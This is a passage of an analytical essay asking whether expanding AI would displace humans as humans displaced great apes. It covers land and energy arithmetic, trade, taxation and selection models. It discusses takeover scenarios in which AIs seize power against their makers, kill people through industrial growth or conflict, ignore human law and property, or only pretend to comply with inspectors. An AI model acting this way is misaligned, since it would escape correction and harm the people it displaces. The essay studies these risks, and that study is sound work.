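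His claim that species expand where they find the best resources mainly predicts which land AI would take first. Farmers also start with good soil and move to poorer soil when the good soil is taken or prices rise. If AI's demand kept growing, it could likewise expand into poorer land at the treeline.

Even if AI stayed within its own territory, its side effects could also harm people elsewhere. In a climate model, covering 20% of the Sahara with solar farms warmed the desert by 1.5°C, and covering half warmed it by 2.5°C, according to Western Sydney University's *Solar panels in Sahara could boost renewable energy*. *Impacts of Large-Scale Sahara Solar Farms on Global Climate and Vegetation Cover* (Lu and colleagues, 2021) found that such farms would bring more rain to the region but drought to the Amazon, warm the planet and reduce Arctic sea ice. People living in the Amazon rainforest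 could lose the forest as a result.

### Sixteen doublings

A simple calculation shows how quickly steady growth could use up the land. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose solar panels yield 40 watts per square metre on average, which is what a panel that converts a fifth of the light would produce at one of Bardi's best sites. Earth has about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ square metres of land, so covering all of it would give:

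40 × 1.5 × 10¹⁴ = 6 × 10¹⁵ watts

Suppose that AI uses 100 gigawatts (10¹¹ watts) and that its demand keeps doubling. The land could supply 60,000 times the starting amount, so demand would reach the limit in about 16 doublings (2¹⁶ is 65,536).

| Doublings | Demand (watts) | Land under panels (km²) | Share of all land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10¹¹ | 2,500 | 0.002% |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10¹² | 40,000 | 0.03% |
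| 8 | 2.6 × 10¹³ | 640,000 | 0.4% |
| 12 | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10 million | 7% |
| 14 | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 41 million | 27% |
| 15 | 3.3 × 10¹⁵ | 82 million | 55% |
| 16 | 6.6 × 10¹⁵ | 164 million | 109% |

After eight doublings, the panels would still fit into an area the size of Afghanistan, and land would still seem plentiful. After twelve, they would cover slightly more than the area of the Sahara. The land on AI's side of Bardi's treeline would fill up during the sixteenth doubling, and taking the human side as well would allow only about 0.6 of another doubling. AI would therefore gain little by crossing the treeline, but if growth continued at the same pace, people would lose all the land on their side in less than one doubling time.

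Panels twice as efficient would add only one doubling, and starting from a tenth of the demand would add just over three. The doubling time matters much more. The land would last 16 years if demand doubled every year, and about 160 if it doubled every decade.

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) estimates how fast machines could multiply if AI-directed robots did all the physical work. American manufacturers produce goods each year worth about half the value of their plant and equipment. If all that output were more plant and equipment, the stock would double in about two years, and Davidson and Hadshar think capable AI could shorten this to a year or less. Later doublings might take only weeks or days as the robots improved. They call their work a rough research note. The step from today's factories to factories that build themselves is large, and the most recent doubling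 in the number of robots took six years.

### What could stop the growth sooner

No real expansion would follow the table to its last row. The calculation assumes that solar panels yield as much on cloudy and polar land as in a good desert, so the limit with today's panels would come earlier. AI would also need chips, transmission lines and buyers for its output, and a shortage of any of these could slow its expansion.

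Raw materials are a less certain limit. Bardi thinks minerals would constrain AI. Davidson and Hadshar point out that shortages have never capped the growth of the world economy, because people found substitutes or better ways to mine. They add that the human body shows what can be built from abundant elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. This offers humans little reassurance, since AI could readily get those elements from forests and people.

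Heat is a firmer limit, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, which the planet has to radiate into space. If nuclear fusion supplied the 6 × 10¹⁵ watts in the illustration, it would add about 5% to the heat that Earth absorbs from the Sun. A planet radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so Earth would have to warm by a little over 1%, or about 3°C, to shed the extra heat. Melting ice and additional water vapour would then increase the warming. Solar panels would add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway, but they would still add some in deserts, where they are darker than the sand.

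Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use simple models to examine how waste heat limits energy use on a planet like Earth. Discover's *How Heat Death Threatens Earth, Even If We Achieve Net Zero* describes three outcomes they consider: a civilisation overheats its planet, stops increasing its energy use or moves some of its activity into space. Overheating would be worse for people than for machines. Computer chips routinely run at temperatures that would kill a person, so AI could keep expanding on a planet too hot for crops.

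AI might also stop expanding because it had enough. The economics writer Noah Smith, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025), argues that an AI able to rewrite its own goals could make itself content with what it had. It would then have no use for unlimited land, water or energy. He notes that people in rich societies have already stopped consuming ever more goods.

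Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Can the AI be satisfied*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reply that one insatiable goal among many is enough to make an AI seek more resources. Even an AI with a modest goal might keep spending resources to check that it had succeeded or to defend the result. This seems too strong as a claim about every possible AI, because a designer could give one a fixed energy budget or a dislike of expansion. But Smith's argument would have to hold for nearly every powerful AI, because a few that kept expanding could still take the land and energy, just as five companies held permits for the entire Tripa swamp regardless of how many others had no interest in palm oil.

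For now, people can limit how much electricity, land and chips AI uses, because companies choose the sites for data centres, governments grant the permits, and workers build the equipment. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023), in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, therefore reject the comparison between AI and species that compete for resources, remarking that "data centers do not build themselves." They accept that this could change if machines took over everything from mining to chipmaking, but think it would take a long time and give people many chances to intervene. Human control over AI's expansion makes our situation different from the apes', but it doesn't protect everyone. A farmer who loses land to a data centre today loses it to other people, who may have good reasons to keep building.

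### The price of Earth's sunlight

Space has so much more energy than Earth that leaving the planet alone might seem an easy choice. The share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance:

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth's radius is about 6.4 million metres, and its distance from the Sun is about 150 billion metres, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose less than one part in two billion of the Sun's energy.

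Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, argues that Earth isn't safe just because it receives a tiny fraction of the Sun's energy. A superintelligence, meaning an AI much more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would still have slightly less energy if it let that sunlight reach Earth. He compares this to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77, about the same fraction of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford it, but that alone gives him no reason to pay. Likewise, even a tiny gain would be reason enough for an AI to take the light, unless it had some reason to want Earth lit.

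Readers of the essay objected that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times $77. Yudkowsky replies that rich people give to causes they care about, so the argument depends on what the AI wants. He adds that an AI that did care about humans wouldn't need a large solar system to act on it. Eight billion human bodies use about 800 gigawatts, a very small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

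Another reader made a better objection. An AI would compare what it would gain by taking something with what it would lose in the attempt, and people would resist losing their planet. The United States could conquer Costa Rica, but it has no good reason to, because even an easy war would cost more than it brought in. The less an AI would gain from Earth's sunlight, the smaller the obstacle needed to deter it. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that a sufficiently advanced AI could kill everyone before anyone could fight back, while losing almost nothing itself.

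Yudkowsky is right that the size of the solar system gives an AI no reason to spare Earth. But sparing Earth would mean giving up only a tiny share of the solar system's resources, so a very weak reason could be enough, whether it came from goodwill, trade or fear of other powers. Anyone confident that an AI would or wouldn't spare Earth therefore needs evidence about its motives.

The apes' history gives some support to the pessimists. Humanity as a whole would have lost very little by sparing their forest, yet people cleared much of it. One reader, writing in the voice of a future AI, says that humans did not set aside Africa for its wild primates and kept only low-value fragments as national parks. This overstates the case, since people also protected some valuable forest, such as the Goualougo Triangle, but parks do tend to be on land that few people want for anything else.

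The apes' decline also shows that land may not be spared even when sparing it would make little difference to a whole civilisation. The swamp at Tripa was negligible in the world economy, but planting it was the business of a company that held a permit. Similarly, an AI that controlled all the Sun's energy might hardly notice losing Earth's share, but if there were many AIs, one with a few solar farms and a nearby rival might find the nearest farmland well worth having.

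### Growth on Earth before the move to space

Bardi's energy advantage applies to panels already in space. Until machines can build more panels there, the factories and launch sites have to be on Earth. Elon Musk has predicted that AI's economic centre will move into space within 30 to 36 months because power and cooling are limited on the ground, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Issues Chilling 'Earth Deadline'*. If he were right, the move would come early enough to spare most land, since even with one doubling a year, panels would cover only about 0.01% of land by then.

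In other accounts, AI leaves Earth much later. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an interview about the effects of human-level AI, the researcher Carl Shulman expects waste heat on Earth to push industry into space. He estimates that the rest of the solar system offers about two billion times as much solar energy and room to shed heat as Earth does. On Earth, he thinks machines might use 5% or 10% of the incoming sunlight, roughly 500 to 1,000 times present human energy use. Davidson and Hadshar likewise expect growth to slow near Earth's limits until machines can expand beyond the planet. If those limits drive AI into space, people would first live through most of the growth in the table. After 14 doublings, the solar panels would need nearly as much land as all the world's crops and pastures occupy now. Damage to the climate could come even earlier, because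 before the tenth doubling, energy demand would exceed what panels on 20% of the Sahara could supply.

AI also wouldn't have to choose between Earth and space. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to humans, who had plenty of land of their own but could keep it and take the chimpanzees' forest too. An AI that wanted only a few solar systems would still start on Earth, and might wreck it in the process.

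Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an indifferent AI would use both the Sun and the living world for energy. By his rough recollection, burning everything alive on a square metre would yield about ten times the energy that a day's sunlight brings there. The strongest reply is that sparing Earth would cause an AI little delay. In a response to the post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls the energy gain a rounding error. He considers climate damage from rapid industrial growth a much more plausible danger than the loss of sunlight, but estimates that keeping Earth habitable would delay an AI by something like a month. For an AI planning to use the resources of many galaxies over ten billion years, a month is about one part in a hundred billion.

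Ryan Greenblatt, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, similarly estimates the delay at under a month, and very likely under a year. He agrees with the pessimists that industrial growth would kill everyone if the AIs in control had no motive at all to prevent it. But because the AIs would lose so little from the delay, he thinks a slight motive would often be enough. If AIs seized power against their makers' intentions, he guesses there is about a 25% chance that their industrial growth would kill a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it would kill everyone. He offers these numbers as speculation, and no data exist to test them.

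A month's delay is a small loss only for an AI that is not under pressure to expand quickly. If two AIs were racing to control the solar system and each doubled its industry once a year, a month's delay would leave the more considerate one about 6% behind. If they doubled every week, it would be behind by a factor of about 20 and might lose everything. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason that humanity would die after a takeover. The apes of eastern Congo were in a comparable position during the civil war, when armed groups with urgent needs moved into the forest and shot them for food.

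Keeping people alive may also take fewer resources than keeping Earth habitable. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a slight interest in human survival might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. Humans would survive, as apes do in zoos, but they would have lost their niche.

AI's early growth on Earth is therefore a more serious danger than the possibility that it later blocks sunlight from space. Moving AI to space could spare people's land if it happened early, or if someone could limit AI's growth on the ground until then. Abundant energy in space doesn't by itself make either happen.

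### Rats, crows and dogs

Great apes may be a bad example to reason from. Rats and crows do well in cities, and dogs far outnumber wolves. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the comparison with chimpanzees is a sample of one. Greater intelligence doesn't generally let one species displace another. Chimpanzees are cleverer than leopards, yet they don't control leopards or the forest they share, and leopards sometimes kill them.

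Several replies to the post suggest that the ability to accumulate knowledge over generations sets humans apart. This fits the evidence from West Africa, where people were living in wet forest 150,000 years ago without, as far as anyone knows, displacing its apes. The apes lost their land much later, to farms, roads and companies. The analogy therefore depends less on how clever AI is than on whether it has a growing economy that can take over land.

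*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay about AI whose goals conflict with those of humans, gives a longer list of counterexamples. People keep bees to pollinate crops, avoid jellyfish because fighting them isn't worth the trouble, and ignore plankton. The essay argues that cooperation, avoidance and indifference are much more common than extermination, but concedes that human indifference has harmed many rainforest species.

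Counting species this way makes coexistence look safer than it is. Plankton and jellyfish are protected because nobody wants to farm the sea where they live, just as apes in peat swamps were once protected because nobody wanted that land. A fairer comparison would be with large animals whose land people came to want, and great apes are a reasonable example. Humans would be in the same position if AI wanted their land. Bees are a different case because humans, the stronger party, need them.

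Rats and crows are harder to dismiss, because they live where human use of land is heaviest. Both can eat what people eat, so people feed them unintentionally. Rats also replace their losses quickly. Davidson and Hadshar report that a rat population can double in about six weeks in good conditions. An orangutan population growing at 2% a year would take about 35 years to double. A city's rats can therefore survive constant killing that would soon wipe out any ape population.

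The chimpanzees of Cantanhez have managed a version of this. They can live partly on cashew fruit because farmers grow cashews to sell the nuts, which the chimpanzees don't eat, and because the farmers don't kill them.

The animals whose numbers have grown most are the ones people use. *Are AIs like animals* reports that livestock make up 62% of the world's mammals by weight. *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, published by CASSE, an organisation critical of economic growth, puts humans and livestock together at 95%, which leaves about 5% for wild mammals. Many farm animals live in very poor conditions, so their numbers are a poor guide to whether they have a good place in the human economy. Pets often do better, but they depend on their owners' affection.

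Like rats, humans can eat almost anything and live in almost any climate, but they multiply more slowly. Even the fastest-growing national populations have rarely grown by more than about 4% a year. The larger problem is that an economy of machines wouldn't leave food lying around. Scientific American's essay is hopeful because humans and AI have different needs, but that difference would also prevent people from living on AI's scraps as rats live on human scraps.

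But people already graze sheep between solar panels, and with enough electricity they could grow crops indoors. If 1% of that electricity ended up as food energy, feeding eight billion people would take about 8 × 10¹³ watts. That is a little over 1% of what the panels in the illustration would produce, but about four times humanity's current total energy use. People would need either their own generators, on land that AI hadn't taken, or a supply from machines that could otherwise use the power themselves.

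## Whether AI would keep humans through trade, dependence or goodwill

An AI that wanted people's land might still have reasons to leave them some. It might profit from trading with them, need them to keep its machines running, or care what happened to them. Apes have had little except human goodwill to rely on, because they can't make deals and hardly any industry besides tourism depends on them. People start from a much stronger position, but it could weaken as AI learns to do more of their work and to defend itself against them.

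### Trade between unequal partners

Comparative advantage is economists' well-known reason to think that people could earn a living beside machines that were better at everything. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than another producer would. The British economist David Ricardo used this idea two centuries ago to show that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is more productive in every industry.

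Suppose an AI can make 100 chips or 50 meals in an hour, while a human farmer can make 1 chip or 2 meals. In the time each takes to make one meal, the AI could make two chips and the farmer half a chip. If they trade one chip for one meal, the farmer can work for an hour and exchange her two meals for two chips, twice as many as she could have made herself. The AI gives up two chips for the two meals, instead of the four it would forgo by making them itself. Any rate between half a chip and two chips per meal would leave both better off.

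Even if the AI became ten times as productive at both goods, it would still gain by buying meals from the farmer, because each meal it made itself would still mean making two fewer chips.

Noah Smith applies this reasoning to jobs in the Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He imagines a unit of computing power that could do $1,000 worth of medical work or $2,000 worth of engineering. A human doctor does $200 worth of medical work in an hour. Assigning the engineering to the AI and the medical work to the human produces more value, even though the AI is five times as productive at medicine. Smith thinks people might earn a lot from such work if AI made society very rich.

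His argument depends on AI being limited by something people can work without, such as computing power. If the limit were energy or land instead, AI's owners could bid up the price until other people couldn't afford food. Smith thinks horses lost out in much this way, when people found more profitable uses for city land and for the labour of looking after them. He therefore wants laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

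*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a future without such laws. In one region after another, farmland earns more under solar panels than under crops, and food becomes scarce. People protest, but by then they have no economic or political power, and most of them starve. This is a scenario, not a forecast, but it shows that ordinary buying and selling could cause much of the harm.

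### When the land is worth more than the trade

Suppose the farmer sells the AI two meals a day, which saves it two chips. If the AI took her land and covered it with solar panels, it would gain 10 chips a day but lose the meals, leaving it eight chips a day better off. Even if she gave the meals away, they would save it only four chips a day. The AI might have to fight for the land, but if the fight used up 800 chips, it would recover them in 100 days.

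If the AI had to respect her ownership, the same land would make her richer. She could rent it out for nine chips a day and buy four meals, each priced slightly above the two chips it costs the AI. Having land that AI wants therefore brings people income if they can refuse to give it up, but puts them in danger if they can't.

Ricardo's theorem answers only part of the question of whether AI would keep humans through trade. It proves that two producers who give up different amounts of one good to make another can trade at some price that leaves both with more than they would have alone. It assumes that each could choose to be left alone, and it does not compare trade with theft. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of a dictator of England who conquers Portugal and orders its people to make wine or cloth. He would still want to divide the work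 efficiently, but he would decide whether the Portuguese gained from it.

The horses in the title come from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on the Sun and superintelligence, in which he argues that comparative advantage did not save horses from the glue factory once cars arrived. The usual calculation assumes that every worker survives, but a horse's work may be worth less than its hay. He makes a similar point about Native Americans, whose labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land. Europeans traded with them for centuries, especially for furs, but still took most of their land.

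One reader of the LessWrong post objected that horses did not disappear. Their number in the United States fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959, then recovered to about 6.65 million. The reader suggested that people kept them because they enjoy riding. If so, horses survived largely because people liked them, which is evidence for goodwill more than for trade.

*What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) gives better reasons to expect people to fare differently from horses. Engines beat horses by roughly the same margin at every task, which left horses nothing to specialise in, but AI's lead over people varies widely between tasks. People can also use new technology, whereas horses couldn't drive tractors. And people own the AIs, so they will spend some of the profits on goods and services that other people provide. Tabarrok accepts that wages could still fall if AI made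 those goods and services cheap enough. Ownership is probably the most important difference, and it is also the one a powerful AI could most easily remove.

### How little AI might gain from human work

In 2025 Seb Krier of Google DeepMind published an online tool that divides work between people and AIs according to comparative advantage. It set off a debate on LessWrong and related forums. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the tool's arithmetic but points out that knowing who should do a job doesn't tell us what it will pay. About a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished, even though they too have comparative advantages. Krier had acknowledged that people would need other means of support, and the post suggests redistribution or a direct share in AI's profits.

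Simon Lermen, who had criticised the tool, replied that AI could get more by doing the work itself than by paying people to do it. The post's author answered that comparative advantage would still apply in theory, but would hardly matter if wages could fall to zero. They disagree mainly about what "apply" means, and both think comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people a living.

Lermen's point is easiest to accept if dealing with people uses resources. A commenter on the LessWrong post compares human workers to a toddler who offers to cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. In the farmer's case, she gives up one chip to make the two meals and the AI would give up four, so trading gains them three chips to share. If the AI had to give up more than three chips to order, collect and check the meals, no trade would benefit both.

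Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens to wages if AI can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. People and AI can't keep doing entirely separate work in such an economy. If only people made meals, computer chips would become ever more plentiful while the number of meals stayed the same. So AI makes meals too, and people earn the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Wages stay positive, and Restrepo expects them to be higher on average than before. But labour's share of total income falls towards zero because the rest of the economy keeps growing without it.

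This result is less comforting than it sounds when applied to the farmer. The price of a meal would settle at two chips, which is what it costs the AI to make a meal itself, and she would earn four chips an hour. She could not hope for a better price, but at this one the AI saves nothing by buying from her. In Restrepo's model, the market is competitive and everyone pays for what they use, so the AI keeps paying her. But an AI that could take her land would lose nothing by ending the trade.

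### Taxing people instead of robbing them

A powerful AI might still hold back if it wanted what people produce. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, compares it to a ruler who can either seize everything at once or collect a moderate tax every year. Suppose the AI gets S in the first year if it seizes everything, but only s in each later year, because people who expect to lose their output produce less. A tax brings in T every year. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value the AI places now on a unit that it will receive next year. The AI does better to tax if:

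δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 10, s is 1 and T is 4, δ must be at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. He argues that the worst outcome could happen only if people could neither punish the AI nor move to a rival AI's territory, and the AI cared only about the short term.

His conclusion depends on theft reducing what the AI can collect later. People may stop working after a robbery, but land keeps producing. If the AI seizes a farm that brings it 10 chips every year, S and s are both 10. The left side of the inequality is then zero, and no amount of patience makes the tax the better choice. A patient AI would have even more reason to take the farm, because it would give more weight to later harvests. People could take their skills to a rival but not their fields, so moving wouldn't solve this.

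Thompson also considers an AI that has only one chance to take from people. The people could protect themselves by producing just enough to live on, leaving nothing worth stealing. The AI would then have to pay in advance for anything more, or ignore them. This defense also works only if the AI has no use for the land they live on.

Armies reportedly spared Rwanda's mountain gorillas for the future income from tourism, while militias shot Grauer's gorillas for the immediate gain of their meat. The tourist income depended on preserving the mountain gorillas' forest, but most apes live on land that would bring in more money without them.

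### Selection for helpful AI

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people, much as people depend on animals. Lo and Zhao examine this idea in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), using a model of natural selection among AI systems. They find that dependence can favour AI that helps people, but only if people direct their help to the systems that deserve it.

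In the model, a lineage is a group of AI copies that share software and equipment, such as one company's family of models. In each round of training and deployment, a failure strikes the whole lineage at once with probability p. Each copy either spends a share c of its resources on a service to people, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour, or spends everything on making more copies. After a failure, people restore a copy with probability s if it has helped them and 1 − s if it hasn't. The AI doesn't have to understand any of this or want to cooperate, because lineages that grow faster become more common.

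Helping people slows a lineage's growth in normal rounds. But if people restore only helpful copies, a lineage that has none loses everything at the first failure, however fast it grew before. Selection therefore favours a lineage in which some copies help, for the same reason that a homeowner pays for insurance. If s is more than one half and people give AI no other rewards, the share of copies that help settles at:

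f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a) / (2s − 1)

Here a is how well the lineage can restore its own copies, as a fraction of how well people can. If the formula gives a negative number, no copies help, and if it gives a number above 1, they all do. The term p/c is the value of the insurance, which rises with the risk of failure and falls with the cost of helping. The rest of the formula reduces this value, because helping brings less advantage if people often restore unhelpful copies by mistake or if the lineage can repair itself.

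The table shows the share of copies that help, calculated from the formula. It uses an example from Lo and Zhao, with a failure probability of 2% per round and a cost of 10%.

| Copies that people judge correctly | a = 0 | a = 0.05 | a = 0.10 | a = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 9% | 4% | 0 |
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even if people never make a mistake and the AI can't repair itself, only a fifth of the copies help. If people judge fewer than about 86% of copies correctly, none help. Once the AI can repair itself about a fifth as well as people can, it makes no difference how carefully people choose which copies to restore.

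These figures also assume that copies in a lineage behave independently. Copies of the same software could plausibly all act alike, which would make a lineage either wholly helpful or wholly selfish. With the same failure rate and cost, even perfect judgement would then favour helpfulness only if the AI's ability to repair itself were below about 0.6% of people's ability to repair it.

### Enough help for people to survive

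The share of helpful copies that selection favours may be too small to keep people alive. Lo and Zhao assume that each helpful copy raises human population growth, that each selfish one lowers it, and that both effects become stronger as AI grows relative to humanity. If there is no limit to AI's influence, the share that people need is:

harm / (harm + benefit)

If a selfish copy does as much harm as a helpful one does good, at least half the copies must help. The best result in the table, 20% helpful copies, would be enough only if a helpful copy did more than four times as much good as a selfish one did harm.

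With a requirement of just 10%, people would have to judge about 92% of copies correctly instead of 86%, even if the AI couldn't repair itself. If they judged perfectly, the AI's ability to repair itself would have to stay below about a tenth of theirs. Between these stricter limits and the weaker ones, some AI would still help people while the human population declined.

Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of values for the failure rate, cost, accuracy and required share. Enough copies of the AI helped in only 2.4% of them, even though the AI could not repair itself in any of the combinations. They stress that this figure is not a probability of survival, because nobody knows the true values. The model also leaves out companies, governments and AI that plans ahead. It is more useful for showing what human safety would depend on than for predicting the outcome.

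If people also reward AI in normal times with a fifth of a copy's normal yield, the share of combinations in which enough copies help rises to 36.4%. All copies help once the reward multiplied by (2s − 1), where s is accuracy, at least equals what a copy gives up by helping. If a copy gives up 10% and accuracy is 95%, a reward of about 11% would be enough. Rewarding AI in normal times looks much more promising than waiting for breakdowns, but the total reward would rise with the number of copies, and people could provide it only while they controlled enough money, energy or chips.

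Several changes could end the arrangement. Lineages might need fewer resources to handle their own repairs than to help people, and in the model this can abruptly end helpful behaviour. A growing AI population might have to share a fixed amount of human repair work, so each copy would gain less. People might also stop checking which systems were helpful, since checking takes effort and everyone benefits from it whether or not they do any themselves.

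AI's complete dependence on people gives them some protection even when few copies help. If AI can't restore itself, it can't recover from failures as the human population falls, so it shrinks and does less harm. In the model, this keeps it from driving the human population to zero. If AI can restore itself and grow without people, nothing stops a human decline from continuing. The outcome can then depend on luck. When Lo and Zhao ran one such simulation 1,000 times from the same starting point, the share of helpful copies reached the required level within ten human generations in 52% of the runs.

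Dependence never protected apes. If every chimpanzee had died a century ago, loggers, planters and miners would have carried on much as before. Humans are much better placed today, because AI still depends on them to build and run its equipment. But machines that could do those jobs would be very profitable, so companies have a strong reason to reduce that dependence.

### Caring about predecessors

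If AI didn't need humans, they would have to rely on its goodwill. *Are We Their Chimps?*, a 2025 essay on LessWrong, argues that AI could care about people. A sufficiently capable and knowledgeable AI, it argues, would probably see humans as its predecessors and identify with them, much as people identify to some extent with chimpanzees. The essay suggests that shared memories would strengthen this bond, and that an AI that also wanted to preserve itself would want to preserve humans too. It doesn't claim that this would happen without careful design.

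Several readers replied that chimpanzees are a discouraging example, since they have few rights. One said that people would readily give up chimpanzees' welfare, numbers and freedom for the many things they care about more. The author pointed to Jane Goodall, who spent her life campaigning for chimpanzees. The same reader doubted that Goodall campaigned because she was intelligent, since leading mathematicians don't regularly become conservationists. Another reader noted that people identify with other humans too, and that it is still unclear whether they will act together to preserve humanity.

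The paper's best reply is that people have limited attention and must choose what to care about, while a superintelligence could care about much more. This would help if apes suffered mainly because people had no time to think about them. But at Tripa, clearing continued through years of campaigning and court cases because oil palm was profitable. A mind with unlimited attention would still have to choose between a forest and a plantation on the same land.

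A stronger argument for goodwill, which a reader of Yudkowsky's essay took from Paul Christiano, is that even slight concern for people might be enough for AI to spare them when it gives up almost nothing by doing so.

Human spending on orangutans gives a rough idea of how much slight concern can provide. It averaged about $58 million a year between 2000 and 2019, less than a millionth of the world's economic output. That fraction is still more than a thousand times the fraction of the Sun's energy that reaches Earth. An AI that controlled the Sun's whole output and set aside the same fraction for people could therefore leave Earth its sunlight.

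The same slight generosity would be most likely to fail humans early on, while AI was still expanding on Earth and sparing their land meant the greatest sacrifice. If AI relied on solar panels on the ground and left a third of the land to people, it could lose as much as a third of its potential energy. An AI willing to give up only a millionth of its income for people wouldn't accept that loss. Orangutans were in a similar position, because conservation spending couldn't match what their forest was worth to planters.

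It is also uncertain whether AI would care about people at all. Yudkowsky remarks that if the billionaire in his essay spent $77 at a time on random things, he would run out of money after fewer than three billion purchases, and there are far more things than that to buy. A low price therefore doesn't make a particular purchase likely. But companies train AI on human writing and reward it for being useful to people, so it seems much more likely to care about them than about something chosen at random.

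Even an AI that cared about humans might value the wrong thing. If it learned to value pleasant conversations or satisfied customers, it could keep a few people comfortable and take everyone else's land. Paying to rescue individual orangutans has a similar weakness, because it can help those animals without protecting the forest that the others live in.

### What people have that apes never had

Premise 4 of the warning is that humans would be to expanding AI what apes are to humans. This is clearly false today, because people design AI, can foresee the danger, and can bargain, make laws and own property. But the warning concerns a later time, when AI no longer needs human consent, so each of these advantages counts against the premise only if it would last until then.

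The human advantage most likely to last is that developers can try to design AI to care about people, whereas the apes from which humans descended had no influence over what humans would value. An AI that did care about people would have no reason to stop just because it had become powerful. But developers would have to succeed while they could still correct their mistakes, and the AI's values would have to survive later training and competition.

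Lo and Zhao show how quickly competition could undo good design. If helping people reduces an AI's growth by 5%, people give helpful systems no advantage, and AI goes through 50 generations for every human one, then the ratio of helpful to selfish systems would fall to about 8% of its starting value within one human generation. This assumes that both kinds exist and can multiply freely. A single dominant AI that protected its own values would not face the same pressure.

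Foresight is a less lasting advantage. No orangutan could have known what a survey team or a drainage canal meant for the swamp, while people have speculated about their future beside machines since Samuel Butler's time. That foresight would no longer help once AI could act without permission, so people would have to use it beforehand. This requires companies and governments to cooperate while each has a reason to get ahead of the others.

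People would presumably still be able to talk to AI, so they could bargain in a way that apes cannot. A farmer might gladly give orangutans some of his fruit if they could promise to leave the rest alone. But a promise is reliable only if the stronger side would lose something by breaking it. A strike would not harm an AI that could do the work itself, and people could no longer threaten to punish it. People might keep some influence if several rival AIs wanted their support, or if AIs cared about their reputation for keeping agreements with one another.

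Laws can restrain AI while people can enforce them, but even then it is hard to set the right penalty. Lo and Zhao consider penalties that slow the spread of AI systems that inspectors judge to be selfish. In their example, the inspectors are wrong 10% of the time. If a penalty removes less than about 12% of a system's growth, selfish systems still spread fastest. If it removes more than about 56%, systems that only pretend to comply do better than honest ones, which inspectors sometimes punish by mistake.

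Once AIs could ignore the courts, human law would protect people only if AIs chose to uphold it. They might do so if they relied on the same law to settle disputes among themselves. But powerful groups can respect one another's rights and still deny them to others. European colonists generally honoured each other's land deeds while taking land from Native Americans. At Tripa, officials similarly put companies' permits above villagers' customary claims.

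Ownership could support people even if their work became worthless. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) notes that AI can make software, design and manufactured goods cheaper while land and energy connections remain scarce. People who owned land, power plants or shares in AI companies could live on the income. Those who owned nothing would need a share of that income through taxes or gifts. Without it, they could starve even if AI respected everyone's property.

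Property rights would also need someone to enforce them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that a sufficiently capable AI might disregard human ownership and seize all physical capital. The AI would then decide how much income people received, possibly none, regardless of any human plan for sharing wealth. The farmer's land could bring her nine chips a day in rent for as long as the AI honoured her title. If the AI took the land, she would lose both the rent and the means to grow her own food.
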